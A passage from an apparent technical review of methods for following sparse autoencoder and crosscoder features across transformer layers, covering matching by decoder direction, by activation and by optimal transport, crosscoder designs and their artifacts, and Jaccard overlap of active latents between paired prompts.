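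Nearest-neighbour matching also always returns a match, even when no latent is similar. Laptev and colleagues traced a layer 24 latent for particle physics back through every layer to layer 0. The labels stay close to science through most of the layers, but the layer 0 latent is labelled as neglect or care in family relationships, which seems unlikely to be an early form of the particle physics feature.

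Matching by decoder direction can show that very few features persist across layers when a close match is required. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied transformers trained on gene activity in single cells and found that only 2–3% of latents matched one at the next layer. Some of this turnover may come from differences between the dictionaries rather than between the layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that two dictionaries for the same location in Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random seed, shared only 30% of their latents.

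### Three ranges of depth

To check whether cosines reflect what happens on actual text, Laptev and colleagues sampled tokens from web pages, children's stories, mathematical texts and Python code. For each active latent, they recorded which of its three nearest predecessors were active on the same token. In Gemma 2 2B, the results fell into three ranges:

- In layers 0–5, many latents had no active predecessor, and the pattern changed a lot from layer to layer.
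- In layers 6–15, the proportions were fairly stable.
- In layers 16–25, more latents had an active predecessor only in the previous residual stream. After layer 18, fewer had one only in the MLP output, which suggests that the model forms fewer new features there.

Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with layer ranges of 0–8, 9–16 and 17–31. It had many more latents with attention predecessors than Gemma did. Laptev and colleagues suspect that the attention dictionaries they trained for Gemma were not good enough, so the Gemma results probably understate the role of attention.

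The last range appears to conflict with Balcells and colleagues, who found the highest turnover in the later layers of GPT-2 small. Both the models and the matching standards differ. Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of 0.95 over millions of tokens, whereas here the nearest latent only has to be active on the same token. A latent whose meaning slowly changes would pass the looser standard at every layer but fail the stricter one.

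Across all layers, the most common result in Gemma was that none of the three predecessors was active. The result could also change from token to token for the same latent. For example, latents with only an attention predecessor on one token often had both an attention and a residual-stream predecessor on another. A latent's origin may therefore depend on the context. A match computed from the weights alone is the same for every prompt, so it can't show this.

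### Removing the predecessor

If a match reflects a real connection, removing the predecessor should switch off the later latent. Laptev and colleagues tested this at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, on 13,106 active latents from 35 web texts. For each latent with at least one active predecessor, they subtracted the predecessor's contribution from the vector at that token, ran the rest of the layer, and checked whether the later latent was still active. The success rate is the share of these latents that switched off.

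The nearest predecessor had a much higher success rate than one picked at random from the five nearest. This is good evidence that the ranking by cosine is informative, since the other candidates also point in similar directions. Removing all five instead of only the nearest made little difference for latents with only an MLP or attention predecessor. It made more difference when a residual-stream predecessor acted together with another predecessor, so the nearest match probably misses some of the causes in those cases.

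Removing one predecessor was often not enough to switch a latent off. Latents with several active predecessors lost less of their activation when one was removed, and most switched off only after all their matched predecessors were removed. Even then, in many cases the latent was about as likely to stay active as to switch off. When it stayed active, something the method had not matched must have kept it on.

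The test leaves out latents without an active predecessor, although these were the most common kind. When the predecessor is in the previous residual stream, a success shows that its direction persisted, but isn't evidence of any further computation. The residual stream carries the predecessor's contribution forward by default, so subtracting a vector of strength f from it lowers the later vector by f × cos along the descendant's direction, even if the layer's blocks do nothing.

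Researchers have since used removal to study whole groups of matched latents. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks latents over seven checkpoints in the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and links them across four layers of each model. It then removes the persistent latents at several layers together to test whether the model depends on them. Removing them together reduces the problem of one predecessor compensating for the loss of another. However, these layers are spaced three apart in Pythia-160M and six or seven apart in Pythia-410M, so each link spans more change than a link between neighbouring layers would.

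### Matching by activation

Balcells and colleagues (2024) instead matched latents by how they activate on text. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and scored every pair of latents in adjacent layers. With 24,576 latents per layer and 11 pairs of adjacent layers, this gave more than 6 billion scores for each measure. Ten million tokens appears sufficient for most purposes, because using 100 million changed the correlations by only 0.0002 on average.

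Latents were compared using correlation and three measures based on whether each latent is active, defined as reaching 20% of its maximum activation. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Sufficiency is how often the later latent is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is.

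Since the method scores each pair separately and doesn't limit the number of partners, it can express both splits and merges. How well it does so depends on the measure. Take the idealised 70/30 split again, and an OR merge with the same proportions. If the inputs divide in the same way as the energy, the scores are:

| Pair | Activation similarity | Jaccard | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
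| Split, larger child | 0.84 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Split, smaller child | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| OR merge, larger parent | 0.84 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| OR merge, smaller parent | 0.55 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Activation similarity and Jaccard similarity are the same for a split and a merge, and both fall as the pieces get smaller. Sufficiency and necessity distinguish splits from merges and detect small pieces as easily as large ones. For example, a multiple-choice addition latent could have a necessity of 1 with a general addition latent even if multiple-choice items are rare in the text.

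Necessity can also be high between unrelated latents. A latent that is active on every token has a necessity of 1 with every later latent, even if it is related to none of them. To keep their examples of logic gates manageable, Balcells and colleagues looked for later latents with exactly two strong partners. If two earlier latents each have a necessity of 0.99, both are active on at least 98% of the tokens where the later one is. With more partners, this minimum falls quickly.

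The correlation threshold of 0.95, which led to the high turnover in GPT-2, came from a small experiment. The experimenter looked at pairs of labels near some threshold, judged whether they meant the same thing, and adjusted the threshold until the result settled. This calibrates the threshold to find equivalent latents, which explains why it misses splits.

Balcells and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict causal effects. They sampled pairs across the full range of each measure, set the earlier latent to zero, and recorded the change in the later one. To keep the dictionary's reconstruction error from distorting the result, they added that error back before running the next layer. The average effect grew with all four measures, though only weakly, and Jaccard similarity predicted it least well. They note that the test can miss a real cause if another latent at the same layer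 has the same effect.

Scoring pairs by their activations still leaves a choice between one-to-one and many-to-one matching. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares dictionaries from different language models, uses correlation with both. Its one-to-one rule repeatedly takes the best remaining pair. In the addition example, this would pair the two multiplication latents (0.9), then plain addition with addition (0.8), and finally multiple-choice addition with option letters (0.2), which again hides the merge of plain and multiple-choice addition.

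### Semantic optimal transport

A more recent method combines activations with geometry. Cao, Do and Thai, in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder directions from different layers aren't directly comparable, and that a single direction loses information about where a latent is active. They compare latents in four steps:

1. For each latent, find the 500 tokens on which it is most active, and weight them by activation so that the weights sum to 1.
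2. For both latents, look up the model's vectors at those tokens in one layer, the one whose latents need a match.
3. Compute the lowest average distance over which one would have to move the weight of one latent's vectors to turn them into those of the other.
4. Match each latent to the one with the lowest such distance. To save time, the method only computes it for the 25 candidates whose average vectors are closest.

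Two latents can match without being active on the same tokens. If one fires on additions in one set of texts and the other on additions in different texts, their activation similarity is 0, but their vectors may be close together. The method is therefore less sensitive to the exact choice of tokens, but a match doesn't show that one latent continues the other on any particular input.

Cao and colleagues compared their method with feature flow and SAE Match on 100 latents per setting. A language model wrote a label for each latent and then judged whether the matched labels were similar. The figures are the percentages of matches it judged similar:

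| Dictionaries | Layers | Semantic optimal transport | Feature flow | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

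The large gains are all in Gemma, where the dictionaries describe MLP outputs. A decoder direction is less likely to persist there, because each MLP block writes its own addition to the residual stream and doesn't carry the previous block's output forward. In GPT-2's residual stream, the advantage over feature flow between layers 5 and 6 is two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. For neighbouring layers of the residual stream, comparing decoder directions may be good enough, and it takes much less compute.

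Most of the improvement seems to come from looking up both latents' vectors in the same layer rather than from optimal transport. When Cao and colleagues reduced each latent to its average vector, the score for matching layers 12 and 13 of Gemma fell only from 58.6% to 55.2%, and the score for layers 12 and 25 rose from 33.6% to 39.6%. For neighbouring layers, 16 tokens per latent gave about the same results as 500.

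The comparison also casts doubt on chaining matches through intermediate layers. Laptev and colleagues built their flow graphs from short steps because they correctly expected direct matching over long distances to be difficult. But from layer 5 to layer 11 of GPT-2, chaining reduced the share of similar matches from 20.0% to 7.8% for feature flow, and from 22.2% to 6.8% for SAE Match, compared with direct matching. In Gemma the difference was small, and chaining was sometimes better and sometimes worse.

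Cao and colleagues also replaced latents with their matches and measured how well the model still predicted text. The methods performed almost equally well. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the losses were 3.775 for semantic optimal transport, 3.774 for feature flow and 3.776 for SAE Match. The evidence for their method therefore comes mostly from labels, the least reliable criterion for judging whether two features are the same.

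One of their experiments avoids this problem. They ran Gemma 2 2B on all 100 sums of two single digits and plotted each latent's activation on a ten-by-ten grid. A latent for "the first number is 5" is active in a single row. Ten volunteers compared the grids of matched latents without knowing which method had produced each match, and they preferred the matches from semantic optimal transport. Matching by decoder direction often paired latents that were both about addition but responded to different digits. The experiment shows that semantic optimal transport can recognise fine differences in content, but because all the latents came from the same layer, it doesn't show that the method can follow those differences across layers.

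Like feature flow, semantic optimal transport matches each later latent to a single earlier one, so it can show splits but not merges. Because the distance works in either direction, a second search that matches each earlier latent to its nearest later one would also reveal merges. The transport fractions of Suvorikova and colleagues can represent both splits and merges at once.

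## How do crosscoders follow a feature through many layers at once?

Latents from separately trained dictionaries may fail to match because of differences between the training runs rather than anything in the model. Crosscoders avoid this problem by using a single dictionary for many layers. Each latent has one activation shared by all the layers and a separate decoder direction for each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

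### From autoencoder to crosscoder

A sparse autoencoder for layer 9 computes its activations from that layer's vector alone, as ReLU(W₉h₉ + b). A crosscoder has an encoder matrix for each layer and adds up their outputs before applying the ReLU:

f = ReLU(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + b).

From this one list of activations, it reconstructs the vector at each layer l with that layer's own decoder:

ĥₗ = Dₗ f + cₗ.

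Latent i contributes fᵢdᵢₗ at layer l, where dᵢₗ is column i of Dₗ. Balcells and colleagues had to trace the panic latent under a different number at every layer of GPT-2. A crosscoder could represent it as a single latent with one activation and a dozen decoder directions. The length of each direction shows how much the latent contributes at that layer, and a length near zero suggests that the latent is absent there.

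Training minimises

Σₗ ‖hₗ − ĥₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + …).

A crosscoder's decoder columns can't all have length one, as they can in an ordinary autoencoder, because a latent's strength has to vary between layers. The penalty therefore multiplies each activation by the total length of that latent's decoder columns, so training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening columns.

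One could also treat all of a latent's decoder columns as one long vector and use its length, √(‖dᵢ₁‖² + ‖dᵢ₂‖² + …), instead of summing the columns' lengths. This gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, but Lindsey and colleagues still preferred the sum for two reasons.

Adding the decoder lengths across layers makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders. If two autoencoders each have a latent for the same feature, with activation z and decoder length one, the penalty is λz for each and 2λz in total. A single crosscoder latent that covers both layers, with decoder length one in each, also has a penalty of 2λz. If the penalty instead used the square root of the sum of squared lengths, it would be only 1.41λz, and the crosscoder would have a lower loss just because of how the penalty is calculated.

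The sum also allows latents to be specific to a layer. If a latent has length 1 at layer 9, adding a column of length 0.1 at layer 10 raises the sum by 0.1 but the root by only 0.005. Training with the sum therefore tends to push weak columns to zero. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm that adding the lengths encourages exclusive latents, whereas combining them into one length does not produce any.

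### Which layers a latent can read

In the basic design, which Lindsey and colleagues call acausal, every latent reads from all layers and helps reconstruct all of them. This can reverse the order of the computation. A latent for "the answer is B" could get its activation from layer 15 and use it to improve the reconstruction of layer 3, where the model has not yet worked out the answer. Two other designs restrict what a latent can read:

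| Variant | A latent reads | A latent reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

The strictly causal design in the table is the cross-layer transcoder. Researchers use it to trace computations, but it can't capture what the attention blocks compute.

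Lindsey and colleagues use a hypothetical merge to explain why they want latents that cover many layers. Suppose the features "addition" and "multiple-choice format" are both present from layer 9 onwards, the MLP blocks of layers 11 and 12 combine them with an AND, and all three features are still present at layer 13. Separate dictionaries for each layer would need 13 latents, five for each original feature and three for the combination. They would also need many links, most of which only show that a feature persists. An ideal crosscoder would need three latents and two links, which connect the original features to their combination.

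A weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents as an acausal one to perform equally well, although it used training compute slightly more efficiently. Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved steadily as they widened the window, with no clear point after which widening it further helped little.

### An 18-layer test

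For their main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. They rescaled the vectors so that each layer counted about equally.

The crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. The penalty is the same whether one latent covers several layers or each layer has its own, so the improvement must come from using the dictionary more efficiently. The crosscoder represents a feature with one latent instead of one per layer, which leaves more latents for other features. This is good evidence that many features are active on the same inputs at several layers.

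The ranking changes when the two methods are compared by training compute. A crosscoder takes as much compute to train as 18 autoencoders with the same number of latents each. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. The crosscoder again had a clear advantage when Lindsey and colleagues counted the latents needed to describe the whole model's activity at once, because a persistent feature adds one latent per layer to the autoencoders' total.

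They then looked at how decoder lengths vary with depth. For most latents, the decoder is longest at one layer and gets shorter in both directions. The decline is more often gradual than sudden, and many latents have a considerable decoder length at most or all layers. Several layers could be building up the feature together, or one layer could produce it and the next amplify it. The lengths alone aren't enough to tell which.

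In a random sample of latents, each latent's decoder directions at different layers were much more similar than chance would predict, but they still changed substantially, even between layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents keep a stable direction, some change direction about as fast as they fade, and at least one persists through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly.

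Even if the model erases nothing, small changes of direction add up over several layers. If each of three layers adds a new perpendicular contribution as strong as the original, the cosine between the first and last directions is only 0.5. This would help explain why matching by decoder direction works reasonably well for neighbouring layers and much worse for layers further apart.

### Before and after an MLP block

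To find out where new features come from, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before a single MLP block and on that block's output. The crosscoder computes its latents from the residual stream alone but uses them to reconstruct both.

Comparing each latent's decoder lengths before the block and at its output revealed three groups. Some latents contribute only before the block, some in both places, and some only to the output. Those in the last group are candidates for newly computed features. The groups resemble the carried-over, processed and newborn latents of feature flow, but they come from one training run instead of a comparison between dictionaries.

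The latents all read from the residual stream before the block, so we can calculate what activates a new latent. Each earlier latent contributes its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the new latent's encoder direction. Lindsey and colleagues often found that the new latent was more abstract than its inputs. For example, one new latent fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs are latents that each fire on one of these words in specific contexts.

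This looks like an OR merge of several specific latents into a general one. But the evidence is anecdotal, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often such merges happen. The dot products also describe how the crosscoder's encoder works, and the MLP block may compute its output differently.

When a latent's decoder vectors had similar lengths in both places, their directions were only weakly similar on average, though this varied a lot. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks pass on many features largely unchanged but write them in a different direction. Each block that does this would add to the drift in a feature's direction.

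### One direction for all layers

A dictionary can also cover many layers by keeping each latent's direction fixed and letting its activation vary from layer to layer, which is the opposite of what a crosscoder does.

| Dictionary | Decoder direction | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | Can differ between layers | Can differ between layers |
| One direction for all layers | Same at every layer | Can differ between layers |
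| Crosscoder | Can differ between layers | Same at every layer |

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) pooled the vectors from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, and learned a single sparse dictionary for them. This was before researchers used sparse autoencoders on language models.

One of their latents has a fixed direction but responds to different uses of "left" at different layers. At layer 0 it fires on the word in any sense, including "left hand" and "left wing". By layer 2 most of its strongest activations are on "left" as a form of the verb "leave", and by layer 4 all of them are. At layer 4, its activation alone distinguishes the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, slightly better than a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another latent fires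 on unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)" at layer 8, after responding to simpler parts of the pattern, such as brackets and numbers, at layers 4 and 6.

A crosscoder can't represent either case with a single latent, because the latents fire on different inputs at different layers. It would need one latent for "left" in general and another for the verb. The "left" latent persists if judged by its direction, but the range of inputs it fires on narrows.

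In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders of this kind, mainly on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They treated the vector at each layer as a separate training example, so every latent could fire at any layer. Because information persists in the residual stream, they expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on.

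A latent tended to be active at only one layer on any given token, but that layer varied from token to token. The measure was the variance of the layer at which a latent fires. Over many tokens, the average latent's variance was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, so latents were not tied to particular layers. On a single token, a latent's variance was only about 1–10% of its variance over many tokens.

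Drift is one possible explanation for why latents are active at only a few layers on each token. If a feature's direction changes across layers, a latent with a fixed direction stops fitting it after a few layers and another latent takes over, even though the feature is still present. To test this, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to translate every layer's vectors into a more similar form before training. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on each token, but the overall pattern changed little. So the brief activations don't come only from a change that affects all features at a layer alike. They could also come from features drifting in different ways, or from TopK's limit of 32 active latents.

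Lawson and colleagues first tried a design like the crosscoder, with one set of activations for all layers, but abandoned it. They objected that with this design they couldn't plot how a latent's activation changes with depth. They also doubted that one set of activations suits all layers, because the vector at a token mostly describes the token itself in early layers and may describe much more of the surrounding text in later layers.

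### How a shared activation can hide a split

The crosscoder's shared activation is also its main limitation for finding splits and merges. Each latent corresponds to itself at every layer by design, so the crosscoder can't show that one latent at layer 9 corresponds to two at layer 10, and it has to represent the change in some other way.

Suppose layer 9 represents all additions, whatever their format, along direction g with strength one. For multiple-choice additions, layer 10 adds a perpendicular direction v, also with strength one. Separate dictionaries would probably have one addition latent at layer 9 and two at layer 10, one for plain additions (g) and one for multiple-choice additions (g + v). This split by format shows that the joint representation of content and context begins at layer 10.

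A crosscoder can reconstruct both layers perfectly with two latents, in either of two ways:

| | First latent | Second latent | Penalty on plain additions | Penalty on multiple-choice additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint from layer 10 | All additions: g at both layers | Multiple-choice additions: v at layer 10 only | 2λ | 3λ |
| Joint at both layers | Plain additions: g at both layers | Multiple-choice additions: g at layer 9, g + v at layer 10 | 2λ | 2.41λ |

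The first description is the accurate one, but the second has the lower penalty. The second also has an advantage under TopK, because it needs only one active latent per input. The crosscoder would then have a latent for multiple-choice additions that appears to be present at layer 9, one layer before the model treats those additions differently. Absorption has a similar effect within a single layer, but here it makes a combination of content and context appear at an earlier layer.

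An acausal crosscoder can easily learn the second description because it can use layer 10 to determine which latent to activate. A weakly causal crosscoder can learn it only if the format can also be detected at layer 9 or earlier.

The decoder directions still reflect what happened. In this example, the two latents have the same direction at layer 9 (cosine 1) but different directions at layer 10 (cosine 0.71). In an OR merge, the directions would differ at layer 9 and coincide at layer 10. Finding splits and merges in a crosscoder therefore requires comparing the directions of different latents at each layer. Following one latent at a time, by its decoder lengths or its drift, would miss them.

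### When a latent seems to be missing

Decoder lengths can also mislead, as researchers found when they used crosscoders to compare two models. The mathematics is the same as for two layers. Each latent has a single activation, shared by both models, and a separate decoder direction for each model. If the direction for one model has length zero, the latent seems exclusive to the other.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this interpretation by comparing the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version Google trained for chat. They trained one crosscoder with the usual penalty on the middle layer of both models and got 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were not. They identified two ways a latent can wrongly appear exclusive.

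In what they call complete shrinkage, the latent is present in both models but weaker in one, and the penalty reduces the weaker direction to zero. A simple case shows how. Suppose a latent has activation z and its true contribution has length cz, so the correct decoder length is c. Training chooses the length n that minimises

(cz − nz)² + λnz,

which is n = c − λ/(2z), or zero if this is negative. If λ/(2z) is 0.2, true lengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.15 become 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The weakest contribution disappears from the dictionary and ends up in the reconstruction error.

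In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the feature in both models but uses a different latent for each. The penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones that fire on the same inputs, so it does nothing to prevent this. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents, one for each model, with a cosine similarity of 1.

To detect both errors, they calculated how much of a supposedly exclusive latent's contribution must be added to fit the other model's vectors. Shrinkage is indicated if the contribution helps fit the reconstruction error, and decoupling if it helps fit the reconstruction itself.

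A second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens instead of penalising decoder lengths, largely avoided both problems. Its decoder lengths also predicted the latents' causal effects. To test this, Minder and colleagues added latents' contributions to the base model's vector and let the chat model continue from there. Over nine early tokens of the response, the half of the candidate latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model by decoder length reduced the gap to its normal predictions by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. In the crosscoder trained with the usual penalty, decoder lengths did not identify the more important latents.

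Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a further problem with exclusive latents, which fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many also responded to several unrelated things. In a simulation with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, exclusive latents again fired more often than shared ones. The difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. The likely cause is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to cover more inputs to be equally useful.

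BatchTopK can also err in the other direction, by missing real differences between models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied models that developers had fine-tuned on something narrow, such as a few false facts. The resulting changes to the vectors were small and rare, so standard crosscoders used their limited number of active latents on features that the original and fine-tuned models share, and missed the differences. Kassem and colleagues had to reserve latents for the differences and train them on the gap between the two models' vectors.

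All of this concerns comparisons between models, but the same loss should cause the same errors between layers. If a latent has decoder length zero at layer 9, the feature may be absent, it may be too weak to survive the penalty, or another latent may represent it there. Shrinkage would make a feature that grows gradually look as if it appeared suddenly and later than it did. Decoupling would make a persistent feature look as if it disappeared and a new feature then appeared. The three clear groups that Lindsey and colleagues found around the MLP block also need checking, because Minder and colleagues saw three similar groups between models and traced them to the loss.

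The test for exclusive latents must be adjusted before it can be used between layers. It takes a latent's direction in one model and looks for the same direction in the other, which is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version. Between distant layers, a feature's direction could drift, so the test could miss a feature that is present. One would instead have to fit a new direction at the layer being tested and check whether the latent's activation predicts anything there.

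### Which layers drive the activation?

A large decoder length at a layer doesn't show that the latent's activation depends on that layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues measured this dependence directly in *fmxcoders* (May 2026). They set the input from each layer to zero in turn and recorded how much a latent's activation changed on average. Their measure, functional coherence, is the sum of these changes divided by the largest. With eight layers, it ranges from 1, if a single layer drives the activation, to 8, if all contribute equally.

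In standard crosscoders, latents got their activation from about 2 layers on average. The same calculation with decoder lengths gave more than 7, so the latents contribute to almost all layers.

Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn features that span several layers, but reading one layer is enough to detect a feature that persists through all eight, and weakly causal crosscoders read only one by design. The result is more of a problem for studies of context, because if a latent gets its activation from layer 15, its activation on a prompt isn't evidence that the feature was already present at layer 9.

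Their factorized masked crosscoder makes two changes. It builds the encoder and decoder matrices of all layers from a smaller set of shared components, so a latent's weights at different layers are no longer independent. During training, it also blanks out each layer's input with 5% probability but still has to reconstruct that layer, which discourages latents from relying on a single layer. The two changes together doubled functional coherence to about 4, but neither did so alone. The increase is unsurprising, since blanking out layers directly rewards latents that can do without any one of them.

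The other results are more informative. For Gemma 2 2B, they were:

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Average F1 of the best single latent on six classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Standard crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
| Factorized, no masking | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| Factorized, 5% masking | 2.07 | 73.0 |

Factorization accounts for the improvement on the classification tasks, and masking reduces it somewhat. One task uses EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. On that task, the best single latent scored 69.9 in the standard crosscoder and 97.3 in the factorized one without masking, so the choice of dictionary could matter a lot for finding language features.

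Demou and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether each latent captures a meaning, such as US states, or a surface pattern, such as digits. In Gemma, the number of latents judged to capture a meaning rose from 405 to 3,319 with factorization and masking. They warn that the judge isn't always reliable on this distinction, and each result comes from a single training run.

None of this removes the main limitation, because a factorized masked crosscoder still has one activation for all layers.

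### Predicting the next layer's latents

A design from November 2026 keeps a separate set of activations for each layer but trains neighbouring layers to fit together. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the dictionaries in order from the last layer to the first. For layers 9 and 10, one training step works as follows:

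1. Encode the vector at layer 9 and keep the 32 strongest latents.
2. Decode them into a prediction of the vector at layer 10.
3. Encode this prediction with the layer 10 encoder, which no longer changes.
4. Compare the resulting activations with those for the real vector at layer 10, and adjust the layer 9 dictionary to reduce the difference.

The link between a latent at layer 9 and one at layer 10 is the dot product of the first latent's decoder direction and the second's encoder direction. The method can represent both splits, where one latent has strong links to several later latents, and merges, where several latents have strong links to the same later one.

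Kaneko and colleagues compared the method with crosscoders and six other designs on eight language models. In GPT-2 Large, a latent's five strongest links made up on average 54.5% of its total link strength with the method, compared with 37.4% for crosscoders and 27.2% for separate TopK autoencoders. Training took about one and a half times as long as for ordinary autoencoders.

They also traced individual latents through GPT-2 Large and found examples of several relations between layers:

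- A latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", persists from layer 14 to layer 17. Its strongest link holds 31%, 29% and 27% of the total at the three steps.
- A latent for speech splits into one for what someone said (22%) and one for who said it (18%).
- Latents for attribution merge into a single latent, with links of 19% and 21%.
- A latent for local syntax gradually loses its successor, as its strongest link falls from 17% to 7%.

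The speech example is close to a separation of content from context, though the separation is within the text rather than in how someone presents a task. The two successors together hold only 40% of the latent's links, which is low for a clean split. In an ideal split, they would hold all of them.

Concentrated links are weak evidence by themselves, because the training objective encourages them. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this and ran several controls, including a direct mapping from the latents at one layer to those at the next, without decoding in between. The mapping's five strongest links held 76.6% of the total, averaged over the eight models, but it explained only 31% of the variance in the next layer's latent values. Treating the layer 9 vector as a prediction of the layer 10 vector did just as well, at 32%. Sparse-to-sparse learning reached 59%, so it captures more than the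 slow change of the residual stream.

Another control gave the dictionaries the same amount of extra training but had them predict the next layer's vector instead of its latents. The five strongest links then held only 31.4% in GPT-2 Large, so the improvement comes from the new objective rather than longer training. Using one encoder for all layers gave the worst links of any design, at 20.7%, so forcing a latent to keep the same index at every layer evidently doesn't make it the same feature.

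In a check that didn't use the links' strength, one language model described latents and another judged whether linked pairs expressed the same concept. It judged that 72% of 50 pairs did, compared with 48% for an earlier method that trains dictionaries to preserve the model's output, and 2% for random pairs. This check favours features that persist over features that split, because the two features produced by a split should have different descriptions from their parent.

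The examples of splits and merges come from the weights alone, so they don't show which latents TopK keeps on a given token. A link from the speech latent to both of its successors therefore shows that the split is possible, but not on which texts it occurs.

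## What does the overlap of active features show, layer by layer?

Following latents from one layer to the next requires a way to match them. Comparing two prompts at the same layer, with the same dictionary, avoids this problem. Latent 512, for example, is then the same unit for both prompts, so we can just count the active latents they share. Repeating the count at every layer gives a curve that shows where in the model two versions of a task look alike and where they differ.

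### Jaccard overlap and paired prompts

A prompt's active set at a given layer contains the latents that are nonzero there. If A and B are the active sets of two prompts, their Jaccard overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. This is the Jaccard similarity that Balcells and colleagues used, applied to prompts instead of latents.

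A paired design compares two prompts that have the same content but differ in one property. For example, the overlap between "What is 17 + 26?" and its French translation measures how much of the active set stays the same when the language changes. The result needs a baseline, because some latents are active on almost any text. A natural choice is the overlap between the English question and an unrelated French sentence.

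### Three ways to combine content and context

Suppose two prompts ask for the same sum in different contexts, and each starts with ten content latents and five context latents. The two kinds of latent could combine in three ways:

- Side by side: the context latents are active alongside the content latents and don't affect them.
- Suppression: the second context also switches off four of the content latents.
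- Replacement: in each prompt, six content latents give way to versions specific to the context, such as a latent for addition in multiple-choice form.

| | In both prompts | Only in the first | Only in the second | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Suppression | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Replacement | 4 | 11 | 11 | 4/26 ≈ 0.15 |

In the first case, the model represents content and context separately. In the second, the context changes how the model represents the content, but there are no joint latents. In the third, the model represents content and context partly jointly.

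We can't tell from the overlap alone which case we are in, because all three can give the same value. Suppressing five content latents in one prompt gives 5/20 = 0.25, and replacing four in each prompt gives 6/24 = 0.25. The side-by-side case gives 10/40 = 0.25 if each prompt has 15 context latents instead of five. If the overlap drops from layer 9 to layer 10, the model may have started to combine content and context, or it may only have more to represent about the context.

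Comparing the sizes of the active sets helps a little, because suppression in one prompt makes them unequal. A third prompt with different content in the same context helps more. A latent for the multiple-choice format should also fire on a multiple-choice question about capital cities, but a latent for multiple-choice addition should not.

Latents that fire on every input raise all these numbers. If five of them are active in each prompt, the side-by-side overlap becomes 15/25 = 0.60, and two prompts that share neither content nor context still have an overlap of 5/35 ≈ 0.14.

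### Changing the script, the wording and the language

Serbian is well suited to paired comparisons because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Changing the script changes the tokens but not the language, wording or meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian, and Serbian in both scripts. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts in total. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

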